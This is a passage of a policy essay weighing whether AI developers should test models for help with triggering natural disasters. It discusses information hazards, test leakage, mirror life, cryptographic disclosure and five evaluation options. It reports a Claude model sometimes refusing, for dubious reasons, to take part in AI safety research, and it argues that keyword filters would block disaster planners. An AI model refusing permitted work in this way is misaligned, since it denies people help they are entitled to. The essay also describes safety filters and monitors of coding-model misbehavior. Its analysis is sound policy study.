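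There is also no publicly known case of someone using an AI model to try to start a natural catastrophe. This is only mildly reassuring, because capable chatbots have been widely available for about four years. Four years without a case would still be compatible with a yearly chance of about 8%, by the formula Baum uses for events that have never happened. Failed or secret attempts also might not become public.

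A stronger objection is that a new evaluation would take people away from other work. The people who could design a good test for natural amplifiers often already test models for biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and that work has serious gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one set of conversations went without the company's biological-weapons filters from May 2025 to April 2026. Fixing a gap like this would probably reduce risk more than a new set of geophysics questions.

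Testing for the risks that developers already cover is also getting harder. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident in its assessment of one internal model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A company that can't measure improvement on tasks it understands well is unlikely to do better with knowledge of natural amplifiers, where nobody agrees on which tasks are dangerous.

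### Why a test could spread the danger it measures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper that distinguished several kinds. A data hazard is a specific piece of information, such as the combination of a safe. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. After August 1945, for example, every government knew that an atomic bomb could work and was worth trying to build. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already public. For example, a printed list of houses with open windows would help a burglar, even though anyone walking down the street can see them.

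Attention hazards matter most here because so much of the information is already published. It is scattered across thousands of papers, so it is of little use to someone who doesn't know which facts matter. To write an evaluation, experts would have to select those facts, put them in order and prepare an answer key, and a key good enough to grade a model might also help an attacker.

The results could be hazardous too. People would learn from a high score that there was something to find, and a detailed breakdown would give them clues about where to look. Even the name of a new risk category could attract people who had never thought of it.

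Test material can also leak into a model's training data. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic attributes one model's high score on a mathematics contest to such leakage. If the answer key to a test about causing disasters leaked, it would not only make scores useless but also spread the dangerous material, perhaps to every later model trained on the same data.

A leak becomes more likely as more organizations write such a test. METR lists twelve companies with a safety framework. If each wrote its own test and had an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, compared with 5% for a single shared test.

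Secrecy also has drawbacks. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro published their worry that asteroid defenses could be misused, which allowed others to point out the practical obstacles. A secret committee that exaggerated a danger might never hear the best objections to its reasoning.

### Mirror life: a public warning

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and natural life generally uses only one form of each. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but some scientists were working toward one, partly to learn how life works.

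In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and spread with few natural limits. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought that creating such an organism would take a large effort and was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to make one, and that funders not support attempts, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of the scientists had worked toward making mirror cells.

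Publishing carried some risk because it told everyone that mirror life might be dangerous. It was still a reasonable choice, because the main protective step was for scientists and funders around the world to agree to stop, and they needed to know why. The long lead time also meant the warning gave an attacker little immediate help.

Openness also allowed disagreement. Ting Zhu, a Chinese scientist who works on mirror-image molecules, has argued that mirror organisms are a very distant prospect and that broad restrictions could hold back useful research. The 38 scientists had tried to avoid holding back such research by exempting individual mirror molecules, which may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

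The warning about mirror life came from specialists in different fields who compared what they knew and argued about it, not from an AI evaluation. That is a point in favor of expert review. But those specialists had a specific project to assess and a small research community to persuade, and experts reviewing natural amplifiers as a whole would have neither.

### Cryptography: a warning without the details

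The cryptographic weaknesses raised a different problem because millions of people already depend on these systems. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

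They did tell the public to move faster to newer encryption standards that rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Defenders can make this change without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old systems.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing helped other researchers without exposing anyone. In December, by contrast, people were relying on the affected systems and would need time to replace them.

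Partial disclosure caused confusion. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), two US government notices on December 2 seemed to disagree. In one, three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while in the other, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". Neither the government nor the companies named the affected standards. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes the increasingly dire speculation that followed, including fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Papers that Anthropic had recently published on other cryptographic problems added to the confusion.

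Some people responded by calling for limits on AI companies' cryptographic research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) disagreed, arguing that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the essay's point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

That argument assumes the weakness can be repaired, as when programmers replace a weak cipher. Nobody can repair a volcano that way, so finding a new danger in a natural system would not automatically help defenders. It would help if it led to better monitoring, larger food reserves or stronger rules, though many of those measures make sense even without the finding. Before commissioning a test, a developer should be able to explain who could use the result to make people safer.

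### Five options

Developers could build a full evaluation, ask a few experts for a confidential review, widen their cyber and biology tests, rely on monitoring how people use their models, or do nothing specific. The options differ in who would hold sensitive results and what those people could do with them.

| Option | Who would hold the results | What finding would change a decision |
|---|---|---|
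| Full evaluation | The developer's safety staff and leaders, and an outside evaluator | The model gives users much more dangerous help than other sources do, so the developer restricts it |
| Confidential expert review | A few specialists, a small team at the developer, and a government body | The experts find a credible way that AI adds to the danger, so the developer adds safeguards or orders a full evaluation |
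| Broader cyber and biology tests | The teams that run those tests now | The model crosses an existing threshold on the added material |
| Monitoring of use | The developer's misuse investigators | Users make serious attempts to get help with causing a disaster, so the developer bans them, alerts the authorities and reconsiders testing |
| None | Nobody | An incident or an outside warning prompts a new assessment |

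A full evaluation can change an important decision when the threat is well understood. After OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, it decided to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company could act quickly because it had already defined "critical" and decided how to respond, but nobody has set such a threshold for natural amplifiers.

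A test for a rare danger would also produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 models give dangerous help, and that a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the alarms would be real. A full evaluation would therefore still need experts to investigate each alarm.

A confidential review could start with that step. A few specialists in geophysics, ecology, infrastructure, food supply and security would spend perhaps a week or two with a model that had few safeguards. They would consider whether it adds anything important to what a determined person could already learn and do. They would not need to write a reusable set of questions, and they could take few notes. One review for several developers would limit the number of copies and avoid duplicate work.

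Developers have some experience with confidential material. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) omits passages that might help people misuse the company's models or would reveal trade secrets. The company showed the full text to an internal review team and to METR, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. OpenAI plans to consult the US government on safeguards against nuclear threats because the subject involves classified information. Outsiders still have to trust the reviewers, but they don't have to rely on the company alone.

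The reviewers could be wrong, because experts may exaggerate dangers in their own field and a small group may share blind spots. The review should therefore include people whose job is to look for reasons an apparent pathway would fail. A finding of no significant uplift would apply only to the models tested, so developers would need to repeat the review after a large jump in ability. The EU code already requires companies that sign it to look for unlisted risks, and this kind of review would be one serious way to do that.

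Broadening existing biology and cyber tests would be easier to justify than a full evaluation. Biology teams could check whether their thresholds and tests cover crop and animal diseases, and cyber teams could focus more on how damage spreads through infrastructure. Both teams already have secure procedures and staff with the right background. These tests would not cover purely geophysical disasters, where the physical barriers are greatest.

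Monitoring how people use a model shows what they try to do with it, which no test can show. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026 and judges uplift by how much faster, more widely and more deeply AI lets people operate. Monitoring doesn't require anyone to write down dangerous answers, but it may detect a problem only after a model has helped someone. Developers also can't monitor people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

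It also depends on people sorting through large numbers of harmless conversations. In early 2026, an internal Anthropic system that looks for misbehavior by the company's own coding models was flagging about 10,000 items a week. Other AI tools filtered and summarized these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. A filter for natural disasters would probably flag many students, novelists and emergency planners.

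Running no specific evaluation creates no new hazard, and it is defensible if the case against one is right. But nobody would know whether that case was right. A company that chose this option would be relying on someone else to notice a change, and outside scientists may not have access to its strongest unreleased models.

On present evidence, a small confidential review and modest additions to the biology and cyber tests look like the best choice. The review would cost little and could settle whether anything more is needed. A full evaluation would make sense only if the reviewers found a specific way that AI adds to the danger, a safe way to measure it, and a decision that the result would change.

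### What refusing questions would cost

A new risk category could make models refuse more questions, many of them from people trying to prevent disasters. A grid operator needs to know how one failure could lead to others. A health official may want to know how an animal disease crosses borders, and a food ministry may need to plan for a year without imports. Out of context, their questions can look like preparation for an attack.

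Overcautious refusals already affect legitimate research. According to Anthropic's February report, Britain's AI Security Institute found that one Claude model sometimes refused, for dubious reasons, to take part in AI safety research. The company considered these refusals rare and easy to get around. An expert tester may know how to rephrase a request, but an official with an hour to prepare for a meeting might give up.

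The benefit of refusing depends on what a malicious user could do without the model. If an answer is in any geology textbook, a refusal delays that person by a few minutes and denies the same help to everyone else. If a model can work out something new and dangerous that the user could not, a refusal may be justified even though it also denies help to others. A filter that reacts to words such as "eruption" or "blackout" can't distinguish between these cases.

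Delay would do the most harm in an emergency. After an eruption like Tambora's, governments would have to estimate harvests, decide how much grain to save and find suitable seed within weeks. Large countries have specialists for this, but many poorer ones have few, so they would suffer most if models refused to help.

Developers could give more access to people they have vetted. Anthropic already manually vets the users it exempts from its biological-weapons filters. For disaster planning, though, vetting would favor large institutions in rich countries over a district official in Indonesia or a volunteer group on a small island. Unvetted users should therefore still get help with warning signs, likely effects, preparation and recovery. If a review found that a narrow kind of help was dangerous, developers could restrict only that help.
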